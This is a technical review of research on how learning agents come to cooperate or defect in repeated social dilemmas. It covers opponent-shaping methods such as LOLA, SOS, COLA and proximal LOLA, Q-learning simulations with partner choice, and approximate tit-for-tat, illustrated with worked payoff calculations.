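In the repeated prisoner's dilemma that Foerster and colleagues used, a player earns 0 for defecting against a cooperator, −1 for mutual cooperation, −2 for mutual defection and −3 for cooperating against a defector. Cooperating therefore always lowers a player's own payoff in that round by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. The discount factor is 0.96. Each strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

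A simplified version shows what the shaping term does. Suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability p after its partner has cooperated and with probability q after its partner has defected, while the partner cooperates at some fixed rate. Each additional time the partner cooperates, it gives up 1 point now and gains 0.96 × 2(p − q) points in the next round. The partner therefore gains from cooperating more only if p − q is above about 0.52. If agent 1 plays tit-for-tat, p is 1 and q is 0, so the partner gains 0.92 points each time it cooperates. If agent 1 ignores what its partner does, the partner loses 1 point each time.

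At the start of training, all probabilities are near one half, so p − q is near zero and neither agent has a reason to cooperate. A naive learner saves points by lowering p and q together. This leaves p − q near zero, so its partner still has no reason to cooperate and also learns to defect. The naive gradient omits the effect of p and q on what the partner learns.

The shaping term reflects that effect. Agent 1 gains 2 points each time its partner cooperates, and it can strengthen the partner's incentive to do so by raising p or lowering q. The term pushes agent 1 to do both, which moves it toward tit-for-tat. Once both agents reciprocate strongly enough, each of them gains by cooperating, even by the naive calculation.

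This works only if the assumed step η is large enough. With every probability at one half and the partner cooperating half the time, the naive gradient pushes p down by 0.48 and the shaping term pushes it up by 3.84η, so p rises only if η is above one eighth. That threshold is specific to the simplified model, but *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar pattern in the full game, where every algorithm tested ended in mutual defection when the assumed step was small.

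Over 50 training runs, Foerster and colleagues' LOLA agents averaged −1.06 a round, close to the score for full cooperation, while naive learners averaged −1.98. Foerster and colleagues put the probability of tit-for-tat at 81.0% for LOLA and 20.8% for naive learning. The 20.8% can't mean that a fifth of the naive pairs cooperated throughout, because naive learners would then have averaged about −1.8. When the agents had to estimate their gradients from sampled games, the LOLA pairs did somewhat worse, averaging −1.17 a round with a 66.4% probability of tit-for-tat.

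Foerster and colleagues also mixed the two rules:

| | Partner learns naively | Partner uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent learns naively** | −1.99 each | agent −1.54, partner −1.28 |
| **Agent uses LOLA** | agent −1.28, partner −1.54 | −1.04 each |

An agent does better with LOLA whichever rule its partner uses, and two LOLA agents do best. A more sophisticated version that treats its partner as a LOLA agent gained nothing from doing so. When it met an ordinary LOLA agent, both earned less than two ordinary LOLA agents do. This is an encouraging sign that LOLA can resist exploiters, but Foerster and colleagues tested only exploiters that learn by following gradients and left open whether a broader search could find one that succeeds.

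### The Tandem game

Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, constructed a game in which LOLA leaves both agents worse off. Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite directions. They choose how hard to pedal, x and y, and a negative number means pedaling backwards. Each tries to make its own loss as small as possible:

L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x

L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y

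The squared term penalizes both riders for working against each other, while the second term rewards each for pedaling forwards.

A naive learner stops adjusting x when the slope of its loss, 2(x + y) − 2, reaches zero. The same holds for y, so both learners stop when x + y = 1. Their losses are then 1 − 2x and 2x − 1, which add to zero. If the riders started with x = y, each pedals at one half and has a loss of 0.

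Now let both use LOLA with a step size of 0.1, and write s for x + y. Rider 1 expects its partner to change y by −0.1 × (2s − 2). Each unit of y adds about 2s to rider 1's loss, so the loss it tries to reduce is approximately

s² − 2x − 0.4s(s − 1)

The slope of this with respect to x is 1.2s − 1.6, which is zero at s = 4/3. If the two riders pedal equally, each pedals at 2/3 and has a loss of 16/9 − 4/3 = 4/9, compared with 0 for naive learners. Letcher and colleagues found the same average loss in 300 simulated runs.

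With the anticipation term, which Letcher and colleagues kept, the resting point for a general step size α is (1 − 2α)/(1 − 4α). The original rule lacks this term and comes to rest at 1/(1 − 2α), or 1.25 here, with a loss of 0.31 for each agent. Both forms overshoot, so the anticipation term does not cause the failure.

If both riders start at one half, each LOLA agent raises its pedaling to 0.54 on the first step. It expects its partner to ease off to 0.492 in response, which would give it a loss of −0.015. But the partner makes the same calculation and also moves to 0.54, so both have a loss of 0.086. Letcher and colleagues call this behavior "arrogant" because each agent pushes forward on the assumption that the other will yield. Neither agent checks whether its partner has yielded, and both keep pushing harder until the penalty for working against each other cancels out the concession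 each still expects.

If the partner really is a naive learner, the LOLA rider benefits from assuming so. The sum x + y levels off at 1.125, but the LOLA rider keeps pedaling harder and the naive rider keeps easing off, so x rises and y falls by 0.025 at every step. The LOLA rider's loss then falls by 0.05 per step and the naive rider's rises by the same amount, both without limit.

The choice between these two learning rules is therefore itself a prisoner's dilemma. In the long run, a rider does better with LOLA whichever rule its partner uses, yet two LOLA riders do worse than two naive ones. The table above shows no such conflict in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each agent does best when both use LOLA.

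Tandem is not a prisoner's dilemma, because each rider's best level of pedaling depends on the other's (the best x is 1 − y). The game also has no rounds and no memory, so neither rider can reward or punish the other as tit-for-tat does. The riders could still cooperate by both easing off to one quarter, which would give each a loss of −0.25, but LOLA makes them pedal harder.

The Tandem counterexample proves that LOLA is not safe in every game. It doesn't show how common such games are, or that LOLA agents overreach in the prisoner's dilemma, where steering a partner means giving it a reason to cooperate. The damage also depends on the step size. At a step size of 0.01, each level rider loses only about 0.02, but learning is slower and the shaping term has correspondingly less effect.

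*Stability and Exploitation in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, 2018), a master's thesis that analyzes a close relative of Tandem, attributes the failure to two false assumptions. LOLA treats the partner as naive, but the partner is another LOLA agent. It also treats the partner as responding immediately to the agent's new parameters, but the partner can respond only at the next step.

### Limiting the shaping term

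Removing the shaping term eliminates the arrogance. Under the remaining rule, which Letcher and colleagues call LookAhead, an agent allows for its partner's next step without trying to influence it. Two LookAhead riders converge to x + y = 1, as naive learners do. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, however, LookAhead agents mostly defect, because they lack the shaping term that leads to tit-for-tat.

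Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) keeps the shaping term but multiplies it by a number p between 0 and 1, which it recalculates at every step. Two limits determine p:

- If the shaping term works against the LookAhead step, it may cancel at most a fixed fraction a of that step. The agents therefore always make some progress in LookAhead's direction and cannot come to rest where LookAhead would keep moving.
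- If the length of the two players' combined naive gradient falls below a threshold b, p may not exceed the square of that length. The shaping term therefore fades out as the agents approach a point where neither would change its strategy by naive learning.

Suppose a and b are both set to 0.5, and two riders start at LOLA's resting point in Tandem. The LookAhead and shaping terms balance there, so LOLA agents stop. The first limit halves the shaping term, so both riders start to ease off. By the time x + y has fallen to 1.1, the second limit has cut p to 0.08. In Letcher and colleagues' 300 runs, SOS agents ended with an average loss of 0.

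They also proved that, in any game with sufficiently smooth losses, SOS agents converge to a stable fixed point if they start close enough to it and take small enough steps. At a stable fixed point, every player's naive gradient is zero and the second derivatives pass a test similar to the one for a minimum. The proof requires the game's matrix of second derivatives to be invertible at that point. Tandem fails this condition because it has a line of equilibria, so the evidence for that game comes from the simulations and from calculations like the one above.

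The guarantee concerns where learning can stop, and that point may be bad. Mutual defection is an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so a rule that stops shaping near every equilibrium could leave the agents stuck at mutual defection. Letcher and colleagues set b to only 0.1 in that game to avoid poor fixed points. With this setting, SOS agents mostly learned tit-for-tat and did about as well as LOLA agents.

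Agents can also do better by leaving an equilibrium. Letcher's thesis gives another game in which LOLA agents move away from the equilibrium and, for step sizes below one half, both end up with lower losses. A rule that always preserves stable fixed points prevents such gains as well as the failures.

SOS can still fail when the assumed step is large. Willi and colleagues tested it in the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other, each wants the other to swerve, and a crash is disastrous for both. With large assumed steps, both SOS and the approximate form of LOLA used above crashed. A version of LOLA that calculates the effect of the partner's step exactly did swerve, so the approximation may be part of the problem in this game.

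The proof of the guarantee also covers only the case where every player uses SOS, which calculates a single p from all the players' gradients together. The guarantee therefore doesn't extend to an SOS agent whose partner may learn by a different rule.

SOS limits the damage from a false assumption about the partner but doesn't correct the assumption. Letcher's thesis describes a more direct remedy, in which the agent compares its partner's predicted step with the actual one and reduces the shaping term when they differ. In Tandem, such an agent would notice that its partner hadn't eased off. It could then correct an overestimate of exploitability from experience, but Letcher considered the idea too ad hoc and developed the two limits instead.

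### Agents with accurate models of each other

Letcher and others had suggested that arrogance came from an inconsistency, in that each LOLA agent models its partner as a naive learner when the partner is also using LOLA. If so, modeling the partner more accurately should eliminate the arrogance.

The obvious first attempt is second-order LOLA, which models the partner as an ordinary LOLA agent. But when two second-order agents meet, each is again one level more sophisticated than the other expects. In the thesis's variant of Tandem, ordinary LOLA agents each had a loss of about 3 and second-order agents about 2.4, compared with 0 for evenly placed players at the naive equilibrium.

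Adding more levels could in principle close the gap, but the calculation doesn't always settle down. Willi and colleagues show that in Tandem, with a step size of 1, the predicted steps grow without limit as the levels increase. Their alternative, Consistent LOLA (COLA), looks directly for a pair of update rules that are correct about each other. If f₁ and f₂ are the steps that the two agents take, the rules are consistent when

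f₁ = −α ∇₁L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂)

f₂ = −α ∇₂L₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂)

for all values of the parameters. Each agent then takes the LOLA step that is appropriate given the other's actual rule. COLA trains neural networks to satisfy both equations as closely as possible.

Willi and colleagues then proved that consistent agents can be arrogant too. In their general solution for Tandem, with a step size of 0.1, one consistent pair of rules has each rider change its pedaling by about 0.171 − 0.146(x + y). Each rider predicts the other's step correctly, but they settle at x + y = 1.17, where riders who pedal equally each have a loss of 0.20. This is less than half the loss of LOLA agents, but naive learners would still have done better.

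The result doesn't depend on this particular solution. Willi and colleagues prove that, for any step size, a consistent pair of linear rules can leave at most one of Tandem's infinitely many equilibria in place. The networks they trained also moved away from the equilibria. So falsely modeling the partner as a naive learner makes the problem worse in this game, but correcting the model doesn't eliminate the problem.

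The definition of consistency still includes the other assumption Letcher suspected, that the partner responds immediately. Each agent chooses its step as if the partner's simultaneous step already responded to it. In the example, each rider expects the other to offset about 15% of any extra push. If neither expected this, they would settle at x + y = 1.

But timing may not be the whole explanation. Pushing harder can benefit one agent at the other's expense, as the match between a LOLA agent and a naive learner shows. An accurate model of the partner doesn't remove this incentive, so two agents that understand how each other learns can still end up in a contest that leaves both worse off.

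COLA did better in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. With a large assumed step, its agents learned a noisy strategy resembling tit-for-tat and came close to the best possible total payoff. But the trained networks satisfied the consistency equations much less well than in Tandem, so this result doesn't show how agents that fully satisfied them would behave. Willi and colleagues call the persistence of arrogance a fundamental open problem for opponent shaping.

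### The same strategy written in different parameters

LOLA's estimate of how far a partner will yield also depends on how the partner's strategy is parameterized, even when the partner's behavior is the same. Suppose a single parameter θ determines how often the partner cooperates, and we write θ as 2u. The strategy is unchanged, but the slope of the partner's payoff with respect to u is twice as steep, and each unit of u changes θ by two. A gradient step with the same learning rate therefore moves θ four times as far, so a LOLA agent would predict four times the concession from a partner that behaves identically.

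In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), Zhao, Grosse and colleagues show that how strategies are parameterized can determine whether agents that use learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA) cooperate. They applied a reversible transformation to the five parameters of each strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The agents could still express all the same strategies, but they no longer learned tit-for-tat. When neural networks represented the strategies, LOLA agents often learned to defect unconditionally.

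Their alternative, proximal LOLA, measures the size of a step by how much it changes behavior. The agent looks for the strategy that minimizes its loss after the partner has responded, plus a penalty for departing from its current strategy. It assumes the partner responds by minimizing its own loss with a similar penalty. Because both penalties compare strategies directly, rewriting the parameters doesn't change the result, as long as each minimization has a single solution.

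Finding the exact minimum is usually impractical, so Zhao and colleagues approximate it with repeated gradient steps. They report that agents using these approximations learned reciprocal cooperation more reliably than LOLA in several settings with neural networks, including when agents had to infer their partner's strategy from its moves.

Proximal LOLA removes an arbitrary source of error in the estimate of how much a partner will yield, but it keeps the assumptions behind arrogance, that the partner responds immediately and doesn't try to shape the agent in return. With squared distance as the penalty and a strength that corresponds to a step size of 0.1, riders using the idealized rule in Tandem settle at x + y = 1.24, where each has a loss of 0.30 if x = y.

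### What an agent has to know about its partner

All these methods except naive learning require information that an agent would rarely have about a stranger. The last column gives each level rider's loss in Tandem when both riders use the same rule with a step size of 0.1, or the equivalent penalty for proximal LOLA.

| Learning rule | What the agent must know or estimate | How it expects the partner to learn | Loss in Tandem |
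|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learning | Only the gradient of its own reward | Not at all | 0 |
| LOLA | Partner's parameters, payoffs and step size | Naively | 0.44 |
| SOS | The same, plus every player's gradient | Naively | 0 |
| COLA | Partner's parameters, payoffs and gradients | By a matching consistent rule | 0.20 |
| Proximal LOLA | Partner's strategy and payoffs | By improving its own reward, without shaping | 0.30 |

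Foerster and colleagues also tested LOLA agents that could not see their partner's parameters. Each agent fitted a model to its partner's observed moves and used the model's parameters instead. The agents played the Coin Game, moving around a grid to collect red and blue coins. An agent earns 1 point for any coin, but if it takes a coin of its partner's color, the partner loses 2. When LOLA agents had access to each other's parameters, about 80% of the coins they collected were their own color. With fitted models, about 60% were, not far above the 50% expected if they collected coins indiscriminately.

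Fitting a model to a partner's moves doesn't reveal the partner's payoffs, which the shaping term requires to predict which way the partner will learn. An agent that is wrong about those payoffs could steer its partner in the wrong direction even with a perfect record of the partner's moves.

Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* notes that learning a sufficiently good model from interaction may often be computationally infeasible. The article describes a 2022 method that doesn't need access to the partner's parameters, but leaves open whether the method preserves stable fixed points in general. SOS was then the only shaping method guaranteed to do so, which it achieves by switching off shaping near an equilibrium.

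## Simulations of agents that learn from reward alone

In simulations, agents that learn from reward alone often end in mutual defection, though researchers have found several exceptions. Mutual defection can arise even when the agents don't misjudge their partners, so correcting their beliefs isn't enough to make cooperation reliable.

### How two naive learners reach mutual defection

*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) gives equations that make the process easy to follow. In its game, a player who cooperates loses 0.5 points and its partner gains 1. As in the simplified model of LOLA, a strategy has two probabilities of cooperating: reciprocity, p, after the partner cooperates, and forgiveness, q, after the partner defects. For a pushover, both are 1. The agents are naive learners, and the learning rate is their step size.

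Suppose an agent starts with tit-for-tat (p = 1, q = 0), has a learning rate of 0.2 and meets a pushover. If it lowers p by 0.1, it defects in one more round out of ten. The pushover doesn't respond, so the agent's payoff rises by 0.05 points a round. Each learning step lowers p by 0.1, so after ten steps the agent always defects, and its payoff has risen from 0.5 to 1 point a round. It never changes q, because the pushover never defects.

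If the pushover also learns, it starts to cooperate less once the agent's p has fallen below 0.5. As in the LOLA example, a learner cooperates more if its partner's p − q is above a threshold, here 0.5, and less if it is below.

Two learners that both start with p and q at 0.5 have a p − q of zero, so each gains by cooperating less. With a learning rate of 0.2, the equations give this course:

| Learning steps | Reciprocity (p) | Forgiveness (q) | Rounds in which each cooperates |
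|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 35% |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 17% |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0 | 0% |

Forgiveness falls faster because p matters less as cooperation becomes rarer. After nine steps both players defect permanently, and neither has an incentive to change, since the other's p − q is only 0.27. The failure results entirely from the starting point and the learning rule. If both players had started with p at 0.9 and q at 0.2, each would at first have learned to cooperate more.

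### Q-learners that remember the last round

Most of the other simulations use Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of the total discounted reward that each move leads to in each situation it can distinguish. After each round, it shifts the Q-value of the move it made partway toward the sum of the reward it received and the discounted Q-value of its best next move. It usually chooses the move with the highest Q-value but sometimes explores by choosing one at random.

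A Q-learner also learns to exploit a partner that always cooperates. Suppose the payoffs are the standard 5, 3, 1 and 0, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent's initial estimates are 30 for cooperation and 10 for defection. Each exploratory defection earns 5 and leads to a next round still worth 30, for a total of 5 + 0.9 × 30 = 32. If the agent moves its estimate for defection a tenth of the way toward 32 each time, the estimate passes 30 after 23 defections, and the agent then defects regularly.

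Two Q-learners that remember the last round can instead learn a cooperative strategy called win-stay, lose-shift. A player using this strategy repeats its move after earning 5 or 3 and changes it after earning 1 or 0. If one of two such players defects by accident, both defect in the next round and cooperate in the round after that. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues proved in 2025 that Q-learners can move from constant defection to this strategy in self-play. Both players share the same Q-values in self-play, so the proof doesn't cover a partner that learns separately.

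Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, studied pairs of agents that learn separately and never stop exploring. They measured how much time a pair spends on each strategy, because it never settles on one. They propose that random moves keep disturbing the Q-values, and that a strategy breaks down when the Q-values of two moves switch order. The strategy that lasts longer should be the one with the larger loss from a wrong move, measured in the situation where that loss is smallest.

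With the standard payoffs, this comparison favors defection. A player that cooperates once during mutual defection loses 1 point. A player that defects once against a win-stay, lose-shift partner earns 5 points and then 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, that is worth 5.9 points, slightly more than the 5.7 from two rounds of cooperation. By Meylahn and Schäfer's formula, no discount factor makes win-stay, lose-shift the more stable strategy at these payoffs. With a discount factor of 0.85 and 10% exploration, win-stay, lose-shift would be more stable only if mutual cooperation earned about 4 points instead of 3.

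They tested the formula on 13,680 combinations of payoffs, discount factors, learning rates and exploration rates, with ten starting points for each and 200 million rounds per run. They scored its predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and always giving the same answer earns at most 0.5. The formula scored about 0.95 at predicting whether mutual defection would fill at least half the rounds, but only 0.6 to 0.7 at predicting the same for mutual cooperation. Many pairs that escaped mutual defection spent much of their time with one player cooperating and the other defecting.

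Win-stay, lose-shift also resists exploiters poorly. Against a permanent defector it alternates between cooperation and defection, and with the standard payoffs it earns 4.7 in total, compared with 9 for tit-for-tat. The defector earns 31.1, slightly more than the 30 it would get by cooperating.

### Exploration when all agents share one network

Exploration can also make an agent less able to tell which move is better. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) placed 900 agents on a grid, where each played its four neighbors. A single neural network estimated each agent's Q-values from the last moves of that agent and its neighbors. The agents explored less and less during training, then played 5,000 rounds with learning switched off. They cooperated less in these final rounds the more they had explored in training and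 the more strongly the payoffs favored defection.

The network's estimates remained stable, but the gap between the values of cooperating and defecting shrank toward zero. Weng and Lee describe this as indifference between the two moves. It looks more like a failure to learn that the moves differ than like learned exploitation.

The researchers attribute the fall in cooperation as exploration increases to the shared network, which pools the experience of all 900 agents and can't distinguish noisy early play from later play. Their best evidence is that cooperation no longer fell when the network also received the current level of exploration and the progress of training as inputs. Either input alone helped only at some levels of exploration.

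Weng and Lee also divided the agents into ten groups, each with its own network. As exploration increased, the single network sustained cooperation only under increasingly mild payoffs, whereas the groups partly recovered at high exploration. But the groups cooperated far less to begin with. To find a threshold at all, Weng and Lee used a cutoff of 15% cooperation for the groups, compared with 55% for the single network. The comparison is therefore weak support for splitting networks up.

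The effect of neighborhood structure is also less clear than their abstract suggests. They write there that random networks eliminate cooperation, but in their results a random network with four neighbors per agent did about as well as the grid. Cooperation was low throughout only in a small-world network, a type that generally has mostly local links and a few long-range ones.

### A population whose members learn at different speeds

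Wolfe and Plotkin's main simulation has 2,500 naive learners that start with random values of p and q. At every learning step, each agent plays all the others, and then all of them update at once. Both probabilities stay between 0.001 and 0.999, so agents occasionally make errors. When every agent has a learning rate of 0.2, the population ends in constant defection. When the rates range from 0.01 to 0.39 with the same average, the population reaches generous tit-for-tat, which almost always returns cooperation and forgives about half of all defections.

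Forgiveness collapses early in both populations. The average agent's p − q is zero at the start, so every agent gains by lowering both p and q. Fast learners soon stop forgiving and mostly defect. Once defectors dominate, an agent rarely sees cooperation to return, so its p hardly affects its payoff and hardly changes. Against a population of constant defectors, forgiveness falls 999 times as fast as reciprocity. Slow learners have barely changed by then. Those that started with a high p now lose their forgiveness but keep their reciprocity, which leaves them close to tit-for-tat.

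For a while nobody forgives, and only p changes, very slowly. The outcome then depends on how many reciprocal agents are left. In a population of only tit-for-tat players and constant defectors, if forgiveness stayed at its minimum, a tit-for-tat share above one third would be enough to move every agent toward tit-for-tat. This threshold follows from a condition that Wolfe and Plotkin prove is sufficient but not necessary, and their mixed-speed population began to recover before meeting that condition.

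They also changed the learning rates at this stage. The mixed-speed population still reached generous tit-for-tat when given equal and sufficiently low rates, and the equal-speed population still ended in defection when given varied rates. Varied learning rates therefore had their effect earlier, by preserving reciprocity during the collapse.

The most reciprocal agents are the first to become forgiving again, and the others gain by following them. By step 5,800 every agent has the highest possible p, and average forgiveness is 0.41. It then rises slowly toward 0.5, where p − q is also 0.5 and a partner gains nothing by cooperating more or less. If forgiveness rises too far, a few agents start to exploit it, and the rest respond by forgiving less. These swings gradually shrink.

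A permanent defector earns about 0.5 a round against generous tit-for-tat, the same as from mutual cooperation, so exploitation brings no extra reward. The generous player still loses about 0.25 a round.

Wolfe and Plotkin tested recovery by moving random shares of the population away from generous tit-for-tat in 500 runs for each version. Every agent returned to full reciprocity in every run with varied rates, but no agent did in any run with equal rates.

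Wolfe and Plotkin also brought an equal-speed population close to generous tit-for-tat by adding small random changes to the updates. A single pair with the same noise still ended in mutual defection. In separate runs without the noise, populations of ten with varied learning speeds had mixed outcomes. The finding is therefore more useful for a designer who controls a large population than for an agent that keeps meeting the same partner. Even in a large population, varied speeds can only preserve reciprocity that some agents start with.

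### What agents know about their partners

More information about partners can help exploiters as well as cooperators. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) trained 32 Q-learning agents, each with its own neural network. In one set of experiments, the agents met random neighbors on a fixed network and saw only the neighbor's last move, which the neighbor might have made against a different agent. Denser networks led to more mutual defection, and when the chance of a link between any two agents was above 20%, most runs ended in complete mutual defection.

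Son and colleagues suggest that an agent with many neighbors is less likely to face the same strategy twice in a row, so the prospect of retaliation matters less, as it would with a lower discount factor. This can't explain why, in networks with a fixed number of links, defection was also more common when the paths between agents were short. They attribute that to defection spreading faster.

In their other experiments, each agent chose its partner from the whole population. Agents saw a candidate's last one, five or ten moves, and in half the settings they also saw its ID number. Without the ID number, the length of the history made no significant difference to the final level of mutual cooperation. With the ID number and only one past move, mutual cooperation fell below 30%. With the ID number and five or ten past moves, it was above 50%, no longer clearly different from the runs without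 ID numbers.

Their explanation is that identities give defectors less to learn. Few agents choose a known defector, so it mostly plays the partners it picks itself and only has to learn to defect against them. A cooperator attracts many partners and has to learn separately which of them to punish. A longer history makes this easier, because the cooperator can learn one response to a record of defection and apply it to everyone. Son and colleagues found that partner choices were indeed more concentrated when agents saw identities, which fits this account, but they did not vary the amount each side had to learn. (Later simulations also vary identity information when training sequence models.)

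Longer histories also had a drawback. Without identities, mutual cooperation spread within the first 50,000 rounds when agents saw one past move, but peaked only around round 100,000 when they saw five or ten. A pushover's record is almost all cooperation, while a retaliator's record includes the defections it used as punishment. A defector that sees more of a partner's history can therefore choose pushovers and avoid retaliators. More accurate information would not stop this exploitation, because it depends on correctly identifying who is exploitable.

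Agents can still need information about how their partners treat others. In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung, Turrini and colleagues trained 30 agents that chose their partners but remembered only the last move each partner had made against them. Fewer than 20% of games ended in mutual cooperation. This rose above 40% when both agents in a pair, not just the one that had chosen the other, learned from the game whether to choose that partner again.

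When one randomly chosen agent watched each game and remembered both moves, mutual cooperation rose above 90% after about 17,000 training episodes. With 50 agents, mutual cooperation was about 85%, but adding a second observer brought it back above 90%. Without observers, agents kept returning to partners they knew, choosing an average of only 1.5 different partners per episode, compared with 4.26 with observers. Returning to the same partners hurt them when one of those partners began to defect.

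Leung and colleagues' agents could tell candidates apart when choosing a partner, but in the game they responded only to the partner's last known move. This may be why recognizing partners did not cause the problem that Son and colleagues found.

The exploration rate affected cooperation here as well. Lowering it from 1% to 0.5% delayed the rise of cooperation, and raising it to 5% kept mutual cooperation below 80%. With more exploration, more agents learned to cooperate unconditionally, and the population became less able to resist defectors.

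### What leaving a partner adds to retaliation

Choosing partners is harder when a new partner's past is unknown. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Defection at First Sight*, trained 20 Q-learners with the standard payoffs in episodes of 20 rounds. After each round, either member of a pair could leave, and both were then randomly rematched from a pool, knowing nothing about their new partners. Mutual cooperation reached about 75% when agents could leave, whereas agents learned to defect when the researchers matched them at random every round.

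Nearly all agents learned to defect in the first round with a new partner and then stay with that partner. In later rounds, most either cooperated unconditionally or played tit-for-tat, and many left a partner that defected, much as Mor and Rosenschein's Opt-for-Tat does. About a quarter of agents still changed partners each round. Because new pairs usually start with a defection, these changes could account for most of the shortfall in cooperation.

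The opening defection only weakly deters agents from exploiting one stranger after another. An agent that defects against a cooperating partner in the second round and then leaves earns 1 + 5 = 6 points in two rounds, the same as two rounds of mutual cooperation. Repeating this over a 20-round episode could earn the agent 60 points, compared with 58 from one lasting partnership. But the agent would need to keep finding new cooperators, and they mostly stay with each other. In a representative run that Russell and colleagues describe, the defectors eventually had only each other to exploit.

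Retaliation makes exploitation less profitable, but the victim has to stay in a bad partnership to carry it out. Leaving also lets the victim find a better partner. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent exploited once by a permanent defector earns 9 points in total if it stays and defects in return, but 25.2 if it leaves and finds a partner that defects once and then cooperates.

Exploiters can leave too, as in Mor and Rosenschein's game. A longer opening period of defection should make exploiting a partner and then leaving less rewarding. After two rounds of mutual defection, an agent that exploits its partner once has 7 points from three rounds, compared with 9 from three rounds of mutual cooperation. Yet when Russell and colleagues let agents learn a separate policy for the second round, most defected in that round as well, and mutual cooperation reached only about 60%. They suggest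 that the greater variety of strategies and frequent changes of partner made it harder to learn which strategies worked well in the long run.

### Which tests of robust cooperation the studies ran

All six studies measured whether agents kept cooperating with partners that were learning, or had learned, in the same way. They tested the other parts of robust cooperation much less.

| Study | Resists exploiters | Recovers after errors | Works with partners not met in training |
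|---|---|---|---|
| Meylahn and Schäfer | Not tested | Tested indirectly, through constant exploration | Not tested |
| Weng and Lee | Not tested separately | Some random moves, recovery not measured | Not tested |
| Wolfe and Plotkin | Only exploiters that arose through learning | Tested by changing agents' strategies | Not tested |
| Son and colleagues | Only exploiters that arose through learning | Some random moves, recovery not measured | Not tested |
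| Leung and colleagues | Only exploiters that arose through learning | Some random moves, recovery not measured | Not tested |
| Russell and colleagues | Only exploiters that arose through learning | Some random moves, recovery not measured | Strangers, but from the same training population |

An exploiter that arises through learning is an easier opponent than a fixed one because it stops exploiting when doing so no longer increases its reward. A permanent defector would continue, and it would have many targets in several of these populations because they contain a high share of unconditional cooperators. The strangers in Russell and colleagues' simulation had all learned the same custom of defecting once and then cooperating. An agent from a population without that custom might respond to the opening defection by retaliating or leaving.

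## Simulations of agents designed to reciprocate

The agents in the last set of simulations had to learn to reciprocate, and many never did. A designer can instead build the rule for rewarding and punishing into the agent. This is easy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because tit-for-tat only has to copy its partner's last move. But in most situations no move is labeled "defect", and whether a step to the left counts as cooperating or defecting depends on what it leads to.

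### Tit-for-tat without labeled moves

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, designed approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT) for games in which each move changes the situation the players face next. The agent trains by playing against a copy of itself under two reward schemes. In selfish training, each copy receives its own reward, and in cooperative training, each receives the sum of both rewards. They tested this in Coins, the game of red and blue coins that Foerster and colleagues also used. Selfish training produced agents that take every coin, while cooperative training produced agents that take only coins of their own color.

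When the agent meets a partner, it starts with the cooperative policy and compares each of the partner's moves with the one the cooperative policy would have made in the partner's place. If they differ, the agent simulates many copies of the game. Half begin with the partner's actual move and half with the cooperative one, and in all of them both players cooperate from then on. The difference in the partner's average reward between the two halves is an estimate of what the partner gained by its move. The agent adds this gain to a running total, the debit.

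Once the debit passes a set tolerance, the agent runs more simulations to find how many turns of selfish play would reduce the partner's payoff by more than a chosen multiple of the debit. It plays selfishly for that many turns, then resets the debit to zero and cooperates again, whatever the partner did in the meantime.

In the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs, a single defection earns the partner 5 points instead of 3, so the debit is 2. If the agent has no tolerance and is set to punish by at least one and a half times the gain, it must reduce the partner's payoff by at least 3 points. The partner loses 2 points from one round of mutual defection and 3.8 from two, so the agent defects twice. The partner's total is then 28.6, compared with 30 for steady cooperation.

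A permanent defector can exploit the agent every time it returns to cooperation. The defector earns 24.8 and the agent 6.3, while tit-for-tat would have earned 9. If the punishment must take away three times the gain from defecting, it lasts four rounds, and the defector's total falls to 19.8. But the agent then also punishes for four rounds when it has misjudged a partner willing to cooperate.

In a tournament of Coins, amTFT made cooperation the better choice for its partner:

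| Fixed policy | Partner's score if it takes only its own coins | Partner's score if it takes every coin |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | 68 | 109 |
| Always selfish | −56 | 2 |
| amTFT | 65 | 32 |

Two amTFT agents scored 63 each, close to the 68 of two unconditional cooperators. Against a selfish partner, amTFT scored −14 and the unconditional cooperator −56. Lerer and Peysakhovich also tested a version of grim trigger that switched permanently to selfish play after any unexpected move. Two such agents scored only 2 each, because there is often more than one good way to reach a coin and grim trigger treated harmless differences as defections. amTFT does not add to the debit when a partner takes a different route but gains nothing by it.

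The evidence from their second game is weaker. The game is a version of the video game Pong in which scoring earns a player 1 point and costs the other player 2. In their summary, the partner of an amTFT agent scores 2.5 points more by cooperating, but in their full tournament results the partner scores −4 whether or not it cooperates.

They also prove that even a partner that knows everything about the agent does best to cooperate whenever the agent is cooperating, if the threatened loss is large enough and the agent's estimates are exact. The proof doesn't cover errors between two such agents. Under the published rule, a cooperating agent counts its partner's punishment as a new defection, so with no tolerance, one accidental defection in the prisoner's dilemma would set off an endless cycle of retaliation that averages 2 points a round. Some tolerance prevents this, but it also lets an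 exploiter defect a few times without being punished, and the agent looks more exploitable while the tolerance lasts.

### Teaching a selfish learner

The tournament used partners with fixed policies. To see what a learning partner would do, Lerer and Peysakhovich fixed the policy of one Coins player, the teacher. The other player, the learner, started untrained and learned only from its own reward.

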